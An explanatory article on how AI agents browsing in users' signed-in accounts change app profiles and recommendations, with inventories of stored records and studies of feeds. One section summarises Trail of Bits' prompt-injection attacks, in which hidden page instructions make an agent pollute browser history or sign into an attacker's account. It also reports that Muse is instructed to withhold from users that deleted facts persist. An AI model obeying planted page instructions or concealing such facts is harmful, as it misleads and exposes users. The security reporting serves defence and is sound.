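# Hidden State Pollution When AI Agents Act Inside Personalized Apps

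## How apps build profiles from activity, and how agents come to act in them

Hidden state pollution is a side effect of letting an AI agent (an AI system that operates apps or websites to carry out a task) work inside a person's own account. The app usually logs the agent's actions as if they were the person's, and later chooses content, advertisements and search results based partly on that log. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a birthday present for a nephew. The agent opens forty toy pages in the user's shopping account, compares prices and returns a shortlist, and the user picks a present. The next morning, the shop's home page is full of building sets and plastic dinosaurs instead of the usual running shoes and cookbooks. The agent did its job and nobody broke into the account, but the user's home page is now worse, and neither the user nor the agent saw it change.

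The case is invented, and no published study seems to have measured how often this happens in ordinary people's accounts. But the mechanism is familiar, and it starts with how apps turn activity into recommendations.

### From logged event to ranked list

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user from a catalogue too large to show whole. When someone opens a page, types a search or watches half a video, the app logs the account, the item, the action and the time. From this log it computes a profile, the stored data that represents the user's interests. A profile can be a readable list of categories, but it is often a long list of numbers without labels, which a model has learned by comparing the account's history with everyone else's. The system then scores items against the profile and shows the highest-scoring ones.

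*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) represents the scoring with a function R(u, i, t), which gives each combination of user u, item i and time t a relevance score. The recommender then shows user u the k highest-scoring items, in order. In a real shop, u is an account, and the formula has no variable for who or what was clicking.

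Apps rely heavily on clicks because few people rate things. A star rating is explicit feedback, because the user states a preference. Clicks, searches, purchases and viewing time are implicit feedback, behaviour that an app treats as a sign of preference, and every visit produces some. Each sign is weak, since people also click by mistake, out of curiosity or for somebody else. A profile can still be accurate as long as most clicks come from interest in the item and the stray ones point in different directions. An agent's clicks fit these conditions badly. It may open thirty-nine pages on one subject to rule them out, and errors that all point the same way don't average out. How far such clicks move a profile depends on how the app weights them and how quickly it discounts old ones.

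What the app shows then affects what the user clicks next, and those clicks go back into the log, creating a feedback loop. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, a shopper picks an item from the recommended list with probability η, favouring items with higher scores. With probability 1 − η, the shopper picks from a separate set of items they might have thought of unprompted. The simulation periodically retrains the recommender on all purchases so far. It started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, about a million purchases over five years. The loop broadened the range of items that individual shoppers bought, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated overall demand on fewer items.

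The same rule can be applied to the nephew case. If toys now hold half the total score in the user's list, and the user takes three purchases in ten from the list (η = 0.3), the list alone makes 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of the next purchases toys. Each of those purchases makes the app more likely to show toys. These inputs are made up, though, and a real user with no more nephews to buy for may simply scroll past. If the app treats ignored items as weak evidence of disinterest, the toys will then sink in the list again. The loop can therefore either prolong an agent's effect or erase it. The simulation doesn't show which would happen, since it contains no agents and models purchases rather than clicks. It also draws 40% of the shopper's "unprompted" options from the account's own purchase history, so if an agent had bought the toy, the model would treat the purchase as the start of a habit.

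### Four ways into an app

Whether any of this touches the user's profile depends first on how the agent reaches the app.

An agent can act in an app most directly through the user's own logged-in browser or phone. For example, OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing browser profile, cookies (small files that let a site recognize a returning browser) and signed-in sessions. The agent's clicks then reach the shop from the same account and browser as the user's own.

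A cloud browser runs on the agent company's computers and holds the user's logins there. In ChatGPT Work, the user signs in through a secure form, and the browser keeps the cookies but not the password so that later tasks can resume the same session, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. Meta's agent Muse works from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Riley's (2026) *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* covered the September launch of OpenAI's Dots, always-on assistants that each have their own cloud computer. Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, according to Ortiz's (2026) *Dots opens up*. The agent uses the same account from a different machine, so a profile that the shop keeps per account should still include the agent's activity,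 but a record that depends on cookies in the user's own laptop browser probably would not.

An agent can also browse logged out. OpenAI said that in its Atlas browser's logged-out mode, the agent used no pre-existing cookies and did not log in to any account without specific approval. The company offered the mode as protection against attackers who might hijack the agent. As a side effect, it would also have kept toys off the home page, but a logged-out agent can't use order history, saved addresses or member discounts.

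The last route is a programming interface, or API, through which the agent sends the service a structured request without opening a page. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The service determines whether such a request adds to the profile, and an agent's developer can't tell from the request whether it will.

Some products don't fit neatly into one of these categories. The browser built into OpenAI's desktop app runs on the user's machine but keeps its own separate cookies, so a site recognizes the user only after they sign in there. Products can also be discontinued. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites might recognize browsing agents, selected seven agents in the spring, including Atlas, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* page now explains how users can recover what they had saved in it. The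 route an agent takes on a given task is therefore a better basis for assessing it than its name.

Restricting an agent to read-only access may not stop it from adding to a user's activity log. Muse lets people grant read access to a service separately from write access, Axios reports. For a calendar, that gives users most of the control they would want. In a shop, however, opening a product page counts as reading under almost any permission scheme, yet it can add a row to the log, so an agent with read-only access could produce all forty toy views.

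### Drift and pollution

Hidden state is whatever an app stores or infers about an account but does not show on the screen where the agent acts. It includes the profile and account standing, which is the trust or risk score a service assigns to the account.

Drift is the change that an agent's activity causes in hidden state, or in what the user is later shown. Measuring it requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the agent. If the user had searched for the present by hand, they might have opened six pages and given up, and some toys would still have appeared on the home page. Drift is then the additional effect of the agent's forty views over those six. If the baseline is no shopping at all, drift is the full effect of the forty views.

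Pollution is drift that makes the profile a worse guide to what the user wants. Let E(P) be the error in predicting the user's choices from a profile P. The agent has polluted the profile if E(P with agent) is greater than E(P at baseline). Plenty of drift is not pollution by this definition. An agent that reorders the coffee its user always drinks shifts the record slightly but does no harm, and one that books climbing lessons for a new enthusiast probably improves it. The nephew example is less clear than it first seemed, because a user who buys for him every year might welcome toy suggestions as his next birthday approaches. In principle, a tester can measure drift from outside by comparing accounts, but measuring pollution also requires evidence of what the user wants, either from asking them or from watching what they later choose.

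Hidden state pollution is easy to confuse with memory poisoning and disclosure. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. Pollution needs no attacker, and it alters the app's records, so wiping the agent's memory does not undo it. In disclosure, an agent gives a site information that the user would have withheld, such as a diagnosis typed into a form. The harm comes from exposing true information, whereas pollution leads to false inferences about the user. A single search can cause both disclosure and pollution. For example, an agent that looks up a drug for the user's mother reveals an illness in the family, and the site may record the illness as the user's own.

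User complaints are a poor source of evidence about pollution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people who had used agents that operate screens. The harms they describe include mistaken purchases and privacy breaches, which users can notice. Users mostly can't notice a changed profile, and someone who does notice its effects, such as the dinosaurs, has little reason to connect them with last week's errand.

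### How much people use agents, and for what

Agents still account for a very small share of web traffic. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) found that they made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November, or about 1 in 300 once he excluded bots. His sample comes from a few dozen customers of his own detection service, so it doesn't represent the web as a whole, but he has no obvious motive to report a low number because he sells agent detection.

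*What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), from Microsoft's web analytics service Clarity, gives a larger count for the shopping season. It covers 18 to 30 November on 979 shopping sites, chosen because they had the most agent traffic. On the peak day, Clarity recorded 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human sessions, or roughly one agent session for every 1,100 human ones. It recorded about 5.1 million agent sessions over the whole period. Three million of these came from Muse, whose users were paid $25 over the holiday weekend for making a first $100 purchase with it.

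Only 10,251 of those sessions, about 1 in 500, included a detected purchase, but Microsoft Clarity recorded at least one action, such as adding an item to the cart, in about half. The sessions without a purchase matter more for the user's profile, because browsing without buying generates implicit feedback but leaves no receipt to remind anyone that it happened.

An earlier Clarity analysis found a checkout event in 25.21% of agent sessions and 14.65% of human ones, across 230,511 sites between 13 August and 9 September. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt these figures. The percentages imply a base of about 1.2 million sessions, although the headline total was 5.2 million. Microsoft did not explain how it detected agents, and it could not separate an agent's clicks from those of a user who took over at the payment page.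 Clarity also infers some events from the text on buttons, which Microsoft acknowledges produces false positives. If none of the other four million sessions reached a checkout, the agent rate over the full total would be nearer 6%. The human rate might shrink in the same way, so agents could still reach the checkout more often than humans, but the analysis does not reliably show that a quarter of agent visits do.

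Growth is also hard to measure. Writing for Microsoft, Naghdy (2026) reports in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* that weekly agent sessions in that analysis nearly doubled in three weeks to almost 2 million, and gives Muse and Dots as examples. Dots launched on 29 September, nearly three weeks after the data ended. Rijo adds that Microsoft did not say which three weeks it measured or how many weekly sessions there were at the start.

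The best evidence on what people ask agents to do is a year old. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified every agent request from 100,000 users of the Comet browser between July and October 2025. Several of the researchers were employees of Perplexity, the AI search company that makes Comet. Personal use made up 55% of requests. Productivity was the largest category at 36%, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%), while managing accounts and using social media came to about 7% each. Around a quarter of requests therefore concerned media or shopping, where personalized ranking is routine. The five most-used sites accounted for 97% of video requests and 97% of music requests, compared with 35% of requests to shop for services. When agents play videos or edit playlists, their activity therefore tends to be concentrated in a handful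 of accounts, on services that depend on recommendations.

These shares need careful interpretation because they exclude requests made in Comet's incognito mode and include actions through connectors and APIs as well as browser control. Early adopters also have a large influence on the data, since the first group admitted to Comet made nine times as many agent requests per user as the last group.

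It is still unclear how many agent sessions take place inside signed-in accounts. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents call through MCP, states that evidence about which environments agents enter is limited. Counting logins would miss sessions that resume from a saved cookie, since these have no login step.

Because a profile belongs to an account, what one person stands to lose depends on how much of that account's activity comes from an agent, not on agents' share of a site's traffic. A shop that gets one agent visit for every thousand human ones may still have customers whose agents do most of their browsing. Standing tasks make that more likely. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, gives the example of a Dot that keeps watching several websites for apartments within a user's budget. If the Dot is signed in, it could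 add to the account's log every day for weeks, including days when the user never opens the site.

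## Listing what an agent session can change

A builder or tester can list the records that an agent session might change before running it, even though an outsider can't watch a site's hidden state change. The list should include who holds each record, which of the agent's actions write to it, whether the user can see it, how long it lasts, and whether the user can delete it. The other details often depend on who holds the record. For instance, an agent company can wipe the cookies in a browser it runs, but it can't remove a search from a travel site's log.

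Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels in Lisbon for her parents' anniversary. She normally uses her travel account to book work trips. The agent works through an extension in her Chrome browser, where she is signed in to that account. It runs five searches, opens 24 hotel pages, saves three hotels to her favourites and books nothing.

Once she had allowed the agent onto the site, those 32 actions would probably go through without any approval prompt. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a commitment, such as a booking or a payment. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse likewise checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something. A builder who lists only the actions that trigger a prompt will therefore miss most of what feeds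 the profile.

### The inventory for one hotel search

The table below is the inventory for the Lisbon task. The entries for the travel site and the advertisers describe what a tester could expect of a typical service, not findings about a particular one. They need checking against the site's privacy policy, its account settings and, where users have a legal right to it, a copy of the account's data.

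| Record | Who holds it | What writes to it in this task | Can the user see it? | How long does it last? | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser history | Her browser, and perhaps her Google account | Each page the agent opens, unless the product leaves agent visits out | Yes | Until she or the browser clears it | Yes |
| Cookies and site data | Her browser; sites read them back | Page loads, sign-ins, answers to cookie banners | Yes, but the contents are mostly codes | From one session to many months | Yes, though this signs her out |
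| Search and viewing history | The travel site | 5 searches, 24 page views, 3 saved hotels | Usually in part, as recent searches and favourites | As long as the site chooses, within the law | Often the visible part; the full log is harder |
| Inferred interests | The travel site | The site's own models, working from the log | Rarely | Until newer activity outweighs them | Seldom directly |
| Advertisers' records | Advertising networks and their partners | Tracking code on the pages the agent opens | In part, through some companies' ad settings | Varies by company | In part, one company at a time |
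| Account standing | The travel site or a fraud-detection supplier | Possibly the speed and pattern of the agent's requests | Almost never | Usually undisclosed | Usually not |
| The agent maker's memory | The company behind the agent | Her request, the pages the agent reads, its own notes | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |

The site's viewing history and its inferred interests need separate rows because deleting an entry from the history may leave the inference in place. The history lists 24 hotels. The site might infer from the same events that she is planning a holiday for two and, if the agent opened the cheapest hotels first, that she has a small budget. Neither inference would help it rank hotels for her next work trip.

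A cookie often holds little more than an identifier, and the company that set it keeps the associated data on its own servers. If a user deletes an advertiser's cookie, the advertiser may no longer recognize the browser, but it may still have the data it collected under the old identifier.

The answers change with the route the agent takes. If it used a cloud browser, the first two records would be on the agent company's machine instead of her laptop, while the travel site would still log 32 actions under her account. A tester can't always predict the route from the prompt. OpenAI states that ChatGPT chooses whether to use a connected app, the cloud browser or both for a given request. Two runs of the same hotel task could therefore need different tables, so recording the route each time is useful.

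### Why a clean browser history proves little

In OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, pages that ChatGPT visited in agent mode did not go into the user's browsing history, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. A user could mistake this limit on local records for a limit on the site's records. OpenAI's launch post, also titled *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), lists other limits on the agent but not this one.

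Loading a single hotel page shows the effect of that limit. The browser sends the travel site's server a request with the page's address and the cookie for the user's signed-in session. The server matches the cookie to her account, returns the page and can log the view. Scripts on the page may then report to the site and to advertising companies how long the page stayed open. If the browser leaves the address out of its own history, that affects a file on her laptop, but the server can still use the request to update her profile.

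A clean history can even make pollution harder to trace. If her home page fills with Lisbon hotels a week later, she will find nothing in her browser history to explain why.

In Atlas's logged-out mode, by contrast, the request would have reached the travel site without the user's session. The site could still have logged it, but would have needed other information to link the visit to her account.

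Atlas could also create a record at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a guide to the browser's data controls, users could turn on "browser memories", facts that ChatGPT kept from the sites they visited. One of OpenAI's examples is a memory that the user regularly browses two specialist tea shops. OpenAI summarized pages on its servers, deleted the page contents immediately afterwards, and deleted the summaries within seven days. The memories could last longer, but deleting the web history they came from also deleted them.

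It is unclear whether an agent's visits could produce such memories. The help page that Willison quoted ruled out reading or writing "ChatGPT memories", but OpenAI treated those as separate from browser memories. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* states that agent mode could use browser memories if the user had enabled them, but doesn't mention whether it could add any. If it could, the user might have had trouble deleting those memories through her history, since the agent's pages weren't supposed to appear there.

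OpenAI no longer offers Atlas. It scheduled the shutdown for 9 August 2026 and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension or sidebar, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Browser memories and cookies from Atlas may remain, and OpenAI tells former users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes them.

### What current products keep

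OpenAI's current options store local records in different places. The Chrome extension shares the user's own browser profile, so every row of the hotel table could apply. The desktop app's built-in browser keeps separate cookies and history, which users can clear in the app's settings, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains.

In the cloud browser, a saved sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears it. OpenAI lets users clear the data for one site or for all of them. Clearing the travel site's data would sign ChatGPT out but would not delete the searches from the travel account. The settings menu accurately labels this control "Browser data", but a user who wants to erase all trace of a task could easily expect it to delete those searches too.

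Meta's Muse can now browse the web in two ways. The original version runs in the cloud and should not change the history or cookies on the user's laptop. On 20 November Meta announced a Chrome extension, which it said 200,000 people were already using. Constantin (2026), in *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar*, reports that the extension browses in the user's own Chrome, inside its own group of tabs. Meta says Muse can't see the browsing history, but Muse may still add to it. Constantin also reports that Muse's activity may show up in the user's Google account, so a hotel search could leave traces with Google as well as with Meta and the travel site.

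Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, reports that Meta treats Muse's web browsing as the user's activity but says so only in its engineering post, not in its launch announcement. Microsoft Clarity's session counts show that websites can sometimes recognize Muse, but a site that does may still add Muse's clicks to the user's profile.

Meta promises that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data on its virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. Constantin describes people asking Muse to find and unfollow Instagram accounts that don't follow them back. This task requires changing Instagram's record of whom the person follows. Because Meta's promise doesn't address activity inside its own apps, the user can't tell from it whether Instagram also uses the change to choose which posts or ads she sees.

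Muse's memory is itself a large record. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on the agent's internal instructions, and Meta did not dispute the findings. Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. It also tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated, and it analyses the day's conversations each night. In the Lisbon case, Muse could correctly record the anniversary but wrongly infer that the user herself wants a holiday in Portugal. If it acted on that mistake, it might search for more hotels, and the travel site would log those searches too.

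Users can inspect Muse's files, which is more than most apps allow with their profiles, although TIME doubts that most users know they can. They can also tell Muse to forget something, but the message in which they mentioned it may remain in the chat, and TIME found that Meta instructs the agent not to point this out. Muse agents also pass on general lessons, stripped of identifying details, to improve the product, and users have no obvious way to withdraw one. Axios reports that, by default, Meta can also use the queries people send to its models, though users can turn this off.

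The most useful feature of Muse for a tester may be its audit trail, which Meta describes as a complete account of what the agent has done and plans to do. Reading it line by line is a good way to fill in the column of actions, but it can't show what a travel site inferred from those actions.

### What a test of eight agents found about stored state

Makers' descriptions need checking, and *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) does some of this for eight products. It reports 15 measurements and 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two vulnerabilities in every product. Only eight of the 30 concern stored state, tracking or the agents' answers to privacy dialogs. Another seven were counted because the agent works only with a model on a company's servers. These seven matter for the last row of the inventory, because such an agent sends details of the pages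 it visits to the company that runs the model.

The study counted a vulnerability only if the agent exposed users to a risk that the underlying browser would not. It compared agents built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, with Chrome. An agent that saves cookies exactly as Chrome does therefore adds nothing to the total, but its cookies still belong in the inventory. Trackers belong there too, for the same reason. Most of the eight agents blocked the same number of advertising and tracking resources as their underlying browsers, and the rest blocked more.

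Ukani and colleagues built a website to test which agents carried state from one session to the next. The site stored the time in a cookie and in two other kinds of browser storage, loaded an image that the browser might cache, and sent the agent to an outside link. The researchers then returned to the site in a new session, both immediately and an hour later. They concluded that an agent had kept state if any stored value was still there, if the image loaded within five milliseconds, or if the link had the colour of a visited page.

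Four products saved state by default: Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director. ChatGPT Agent kept cookies but no browsing history, so an empty history did not mean the session had started without saved data. Director was the only one of the four that neither told users it was saving state nor let them delete it.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, isn't among the four, which is surprising because it works inside the user's existing Chrome, where cookies and history normally persist between sessions. A tester shouldn't take the result as evidence that Claude leaves nothing behind there. The findings for Project Mariner don't carry over to Gemini in Chrome either, since Mariner was a research prototype running on cloud machines. For Gemini, the safest course is to repeat the test in a spare Chrome profile, then check the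 browser history and the Google account's activity page.

Ukani and colleagues also checked whether a tracker could follow an agent from one site to another. Browsers can prevent this by giving a tracker separate storage on each site where it appears. Amazon's Nova Act and the open-source Browser Use separated fewer kinds of storage than Chrome does, so an advertising company present on both the travel site and an airline's site would be more likely to link the two visits.

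Agents can directly affect what advertisers may store by how they respond to cookie banners. Each banner in the test had one button to accept all cookies and another to refuse them all. When the page's contents were unavailable until the agent responded, Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent, Nova Act and both versions of Browser Use accepted, while Claude for Chrome and Director refused. Comet's built-in blocker stopped the banner from loading.

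An agent's response to a cookie banner could also change with the page's design. Claude Computer Use rejected cookies when the banner left the page readable, closed the banner when it covered the text, and accepted cookies when it had to choose. One version of Browser Use accepted cookies everywhere because it came with an extension that dismisses banners by accepting them. Browser Use also granted every request to send notifications. That permission can outlast the task, so a tester should add it to the list.

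The researchers ran these tests in 2025 on pages they controlled, and several of the products have changed since. The tests are good evidence that agents differ in what they leave in a browser, but they did not measure what a real travel site or shop adds to a signed-in account.

### When the agent and the user share a browser

Some agents write directly into the user's own browser rather than a separate one. The security firm Trail of Bits examined several browsers with built-in agents and traced their weaknesses to poor isolation between the agent and the user's data. The firm's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* doesn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure, so a tester can't use it to check whether a particular browser is affected.

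Trail of Bits found that the browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies when an agent requests a page. Some also add the pages an agent visits to the user's history, or give the agent a tool to do so. The firm showed that an attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions on a web page that made the agent fill the history with illegal sites. It calls this attack "history pollution", which affects the browser's list of visited pages, not an app's profile of the user. An agent doing an ordinary hotel search would add pages to the history in the same way.

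In another attack, a malicious page got the agent to open a sign-in link that silently logged the user into the attacker's account. Trail of Bits was concerned that people might then reveal private information there. An inventory should therefore include which account is active at the start and end of a session. Even without an attacker, the user's next searches could end up in the wrong profile if an agent switches between a work account and a personal one.

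As a short-term fix, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that can't use the person's cookies, history or local storage. Because the agent then can't use existing logins, the firm suggests asking the user to sign in again inside the separate browser when a task requires it. OpenAI's cloud browser already works much like this. In the Lisbon example, a separate browser would protect the history and cookies on her laptop and make it harder for advertisers to connect the hotel pages with her other browsing. But once she signed in to the travel site, the five searches, 24 page views and three saved hotels would still go into her account.

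## Estimating the effect on recommendations and feeds

The effect of an agent's searches and page views on a user's recommendations depends on the formula that turns the account's log into a profile. Few services publish their formula, so an outsider can't calculate the effect exactly. A few simple formulas give a wide range of estimates, which experiments on real services narrow somewhat.

### Forty clicks under three formulas

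In the birthday example, the agent opened forty toy pages, while the user might have opened six by hand. Suppose the account had no toy clicks before the errand and gets none afterwards.

One simple formula gives more weight to recent activity by moving the profile 2% of the way towards the topic of each click. The first toy click gives toys 2% of the profile, the second adds 2% of the remaining 98%, and after n clicks the share is 1 − 0.98^n. Forty clicks give toys 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Each later click on something else multiplies that share by 0.98, so the user needs about 120 such clicks to bring it below 5%.

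An app could instead take a plain average over the account's whole history. If the user had made 1,000 earlier clicks, the agent's forty would make up 3.8% of the total (40 out of 1,040). If the app counted only the last five clicks, toys would fill the profile and then disappear after the user's next five clicks.

| Formula | Toys' share after 6 clicks by hand | After the agent's 40 clicks | After 120 later clicks by the user |
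|---|---|---|---|
| Each click moves the profile 2% | 11% | 55% | Just under 5% |
| Plain average, 1,000 earlier clicks | 0.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Last five clicks only | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and no real shop is likely to use anything so simple, but they show that a large effect can fade sooner than a small one. By about the 140th later click, toys have a smaller share under the 2% rule than under the plain average, where their share never quite reaches zero. With the five-click window, the agent adds no drift compared with shopping by hand, because six clicks already fill the window.

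Under the 2% rule, recovery also depends on how many clicks the person makes, not how many days pass. Someone who opens ten pages a day would be rid of the toys in under two weeks, but someone who opens ten pages a month would need a year, unless the shop also gives clicks less weight as they get older.

A builder can do the same calculation for any task. The 24 hotel pages in the Lisbon search make up 38% of the profile under the 2% rule and 2.3% under the plain average. If even the higher figure would do no harm, the builder has little reason to measure further.

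Real systems differ in how strongly they favour recent activity, whether they use a separate model for the current session, and how much weight they give each kind of action. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) simulates a social feed that scores each post by its similarity to the user's written biography, then multiplies that score by a factor based on the five most recent likes. An agent could replace all five likes in a minute, but the biography would stay the same, and the likes can at most double a post's score.

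The effect on recommendations depends on how much weight a platform gives each signal. A shop that built its profile from purchases alone would ignore forty toy views and record only the one toy purchased. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), video and social platforms infer preferences mainly from viewing time, completion, shares and comments. An agent that opens a video, reads the title and leaves may barely affect the profile on those platforms, while one that lets the video play to the end could signal strong interest.

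### What forged clicks did to real accounts

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that automated activity could change what YouTube, Google and Amazon displayed to an account holder. The researchers built web pages that made a visitor's browser silently send requests to one of these services, a method they called a pollution attack. The requests carried the visitor's own cookies, so the service logged them as the visitor's searches and views.

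On YouTube, each fake view took two requests, one to register that the video had started and another to register that the viewer had watched it for a long time. The first request alone did not count as interest and only stopped YouTube from recommending that video again. The researchers picked videos that would lead YouTube to recommend a particular channel. On new accounts, this worked for all 100 channels they tried, in all 114 test viewings.

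Recommendations on real accounts were harder to change. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 (64%) saw a promoted video in the suggestions beside each of the three videos they watched next. Among the ten volunteers who shared their histories, longer histories generally gave more protection, as a plain average would predict. But the relationship was loose, and one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed the promoted videos nearly 80% of the time.

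Google's search results appeared to draw on both a short-term and a long-term profile. Injecting a few well-chosen keywords moved 371 of 846 pages (44%) higher on the first page of results, but the effect lasted only ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. Injecting 25 searches had a more lasting effect, raising 17% of 4,959 first-page results and keeping them there through 20 unrelated searches. Fewer than 1% of lower-ranked pages reached the first page and stayed.

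In a follow-up test of 100 lasting changes, 72% remained after another 60 searches. The researchers also tried their successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts, where 97% of the short-term attacks and 78% of the lasting ones worked again.

At the time, Amazon built several lists on its home page from the products a customer had just viewed and the customer's latest search. It kept this information in a browser cookie, so the lists were tied to the browser, not the account. A single well-chosen view or search put a targeted best-seller on the home page about 78% of the time. The researchers tested this only on new accounts because they reasoned that older history did not affect these lists.

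An ordinary errand should have less effect than these attacks, because Xing, Meng and colleagues chose their clicks to move a particular result. For the lasting Google attacks, they tried 25 sets of keywords per page and kept the best. The YouTube volunteers checked their suggestions immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how long that effect lasted. All three services have also changed a great deal since.

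The services counted activity as a sign of interest even when the account holder never intended it. That finding carries over to agents, but the proposed defence would not help with them. A site can reject forged requests by requiring each one to include a token the site issued, but an agent in a signed-in browser loads the real page and gets the token with it.

### How quickly feeds respond, and for how long

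More recent audits measure how quickly video platforms respond to an account's behaviour, mostly using sock-puppet accounts, whose behaviour the researchers choose. Some of these accounts follow a fixed script, while others use a language model to decide which videos fit an assigned interest. None of the audits described here tested a commercial agent running an errand for a real user.

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each video in an account's feed matched the account's interest. When a video matched, the account rewatched it, liked it and followed its creator. TikTok began to show noticeably more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for accounts interested in gaming, 140 for accounts interested in food, and 93 for accounts interested in both. These counts include videos that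 the accounts scrolled past, so the change took fewer likes. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming and 52% for food.

Searching for a topic can shape a feed faster. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, using GPT-4.1 to choose which videos to watch. Each account first searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos for each interest. After waiting a day, it browsed its feed for up to an hour a day, in most cases over 15 days. An agent might do something fairly similar if a user asked it to collect videos on a subject, although it would have less reason to like and bookmark them.

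The effect of watching 25 videos varied widely by topic. Accounts that started with US politics received 5,117 political videos over the period. All the accounts also watched any cooking videos they came across, as a neutral comparison, and politics and cooking together soon filled 60–80% of the politics accounts' feeds. Accounts that started with the flat-earth theory received 735 videos on it, those that started with vaccination received 126, and those that started with climate change received only six. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation, though supply and popularity may also play a part. A tester who tried only one topic could conclude that 25 videos do nothing or that they take over the feed, depending on the topic chosen.

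On YouTube Shorts, viewing time alone was enough to change the recommendations. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, scripted logged-out sessions of 50 recommendations each. In some sessions, the script watched every video for three seconds. In the others, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant GPT-4o rated the title. Longer viewing roughly doubled the recommendations' total relevance to the broad topic of Russia, from 8.1 to 15.9, and more than doubled it for China. For the narrower topic of the South China Sea dispute, total relevance rose only from 5.1 to 5.8. Even in the sessions with the largest effect, most recommendations had little to do with the topic.

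The sensitivity to seconds matters because agents are slow. In *The adventures of AI agents on social media*, a blog post from the advertising company WPP, Stavrou and Gkikizas put a multimodal model's typical response time at four to eight seconds and people's average attention to a mobile video at 1.7 seconds. An agent that leaves a video playing while it decides whether to skip it can therefore signal interest in every video it considers. A builder can probably avoid some of this by pausing playback while the model works, but the platform may also count time on the page.

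An agent that browses a feed unattended can also add new interests to the user's profile. Stavrou and Gkikizas gave two agents invented personalities and had a multimodal model decide how each would react to every post. Within the first session, 60–80% of the feed matched the agents' declared interests. The platform then showed them other subjects, and they engaged with some of them. By the fifth session, the agent posing as a finance analyst was regularly watching food and psychology videos. The evidence is largely anecdotal, since it comes from only two agents on one unnamed platform, but it shows the feedback loop running without a human.

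There is less evidence on how quickly these effects fade. The best comes from *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). Scripted, logged-in accounts replayed the viewing histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right video, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate content. After 30 to 40 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the account had first watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right history. This would happen if the sidebar depended on a short window of recent views. The home page changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still had a few far-right recommendations after 90 moderate videos.

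A week after an agent has used YouTube, the home page is therefore a better place to check for its effect than the sidebar, which may be better in the first few minutes. Neither figure applies directly to an agent, since these accounts started with the unwanted interest and had no older history to return to. Recovery could be quicker for a user with years of viewing history and a single afternoon of unusual viewing.

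These counts also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time. The 66-video figure can help builders decide how long to run a test, but they shouldn't use it as a safe limit for an agent.

### Why an agent's clicks are poor evidence of taste

A feed that responds quickly to clicks doesn't harm the user if those clicks reflect what the user likes, but agents' clicks often won't, partly because of how agents shop.

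Opening pages only to rule them out is part of what makes an agent useful. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems pick products for particular people, concludes that good picks depend on exploring widely and comparing alternatives. A thorough agent is therefore likely to pollute the user's profile more than one that opens few pages.

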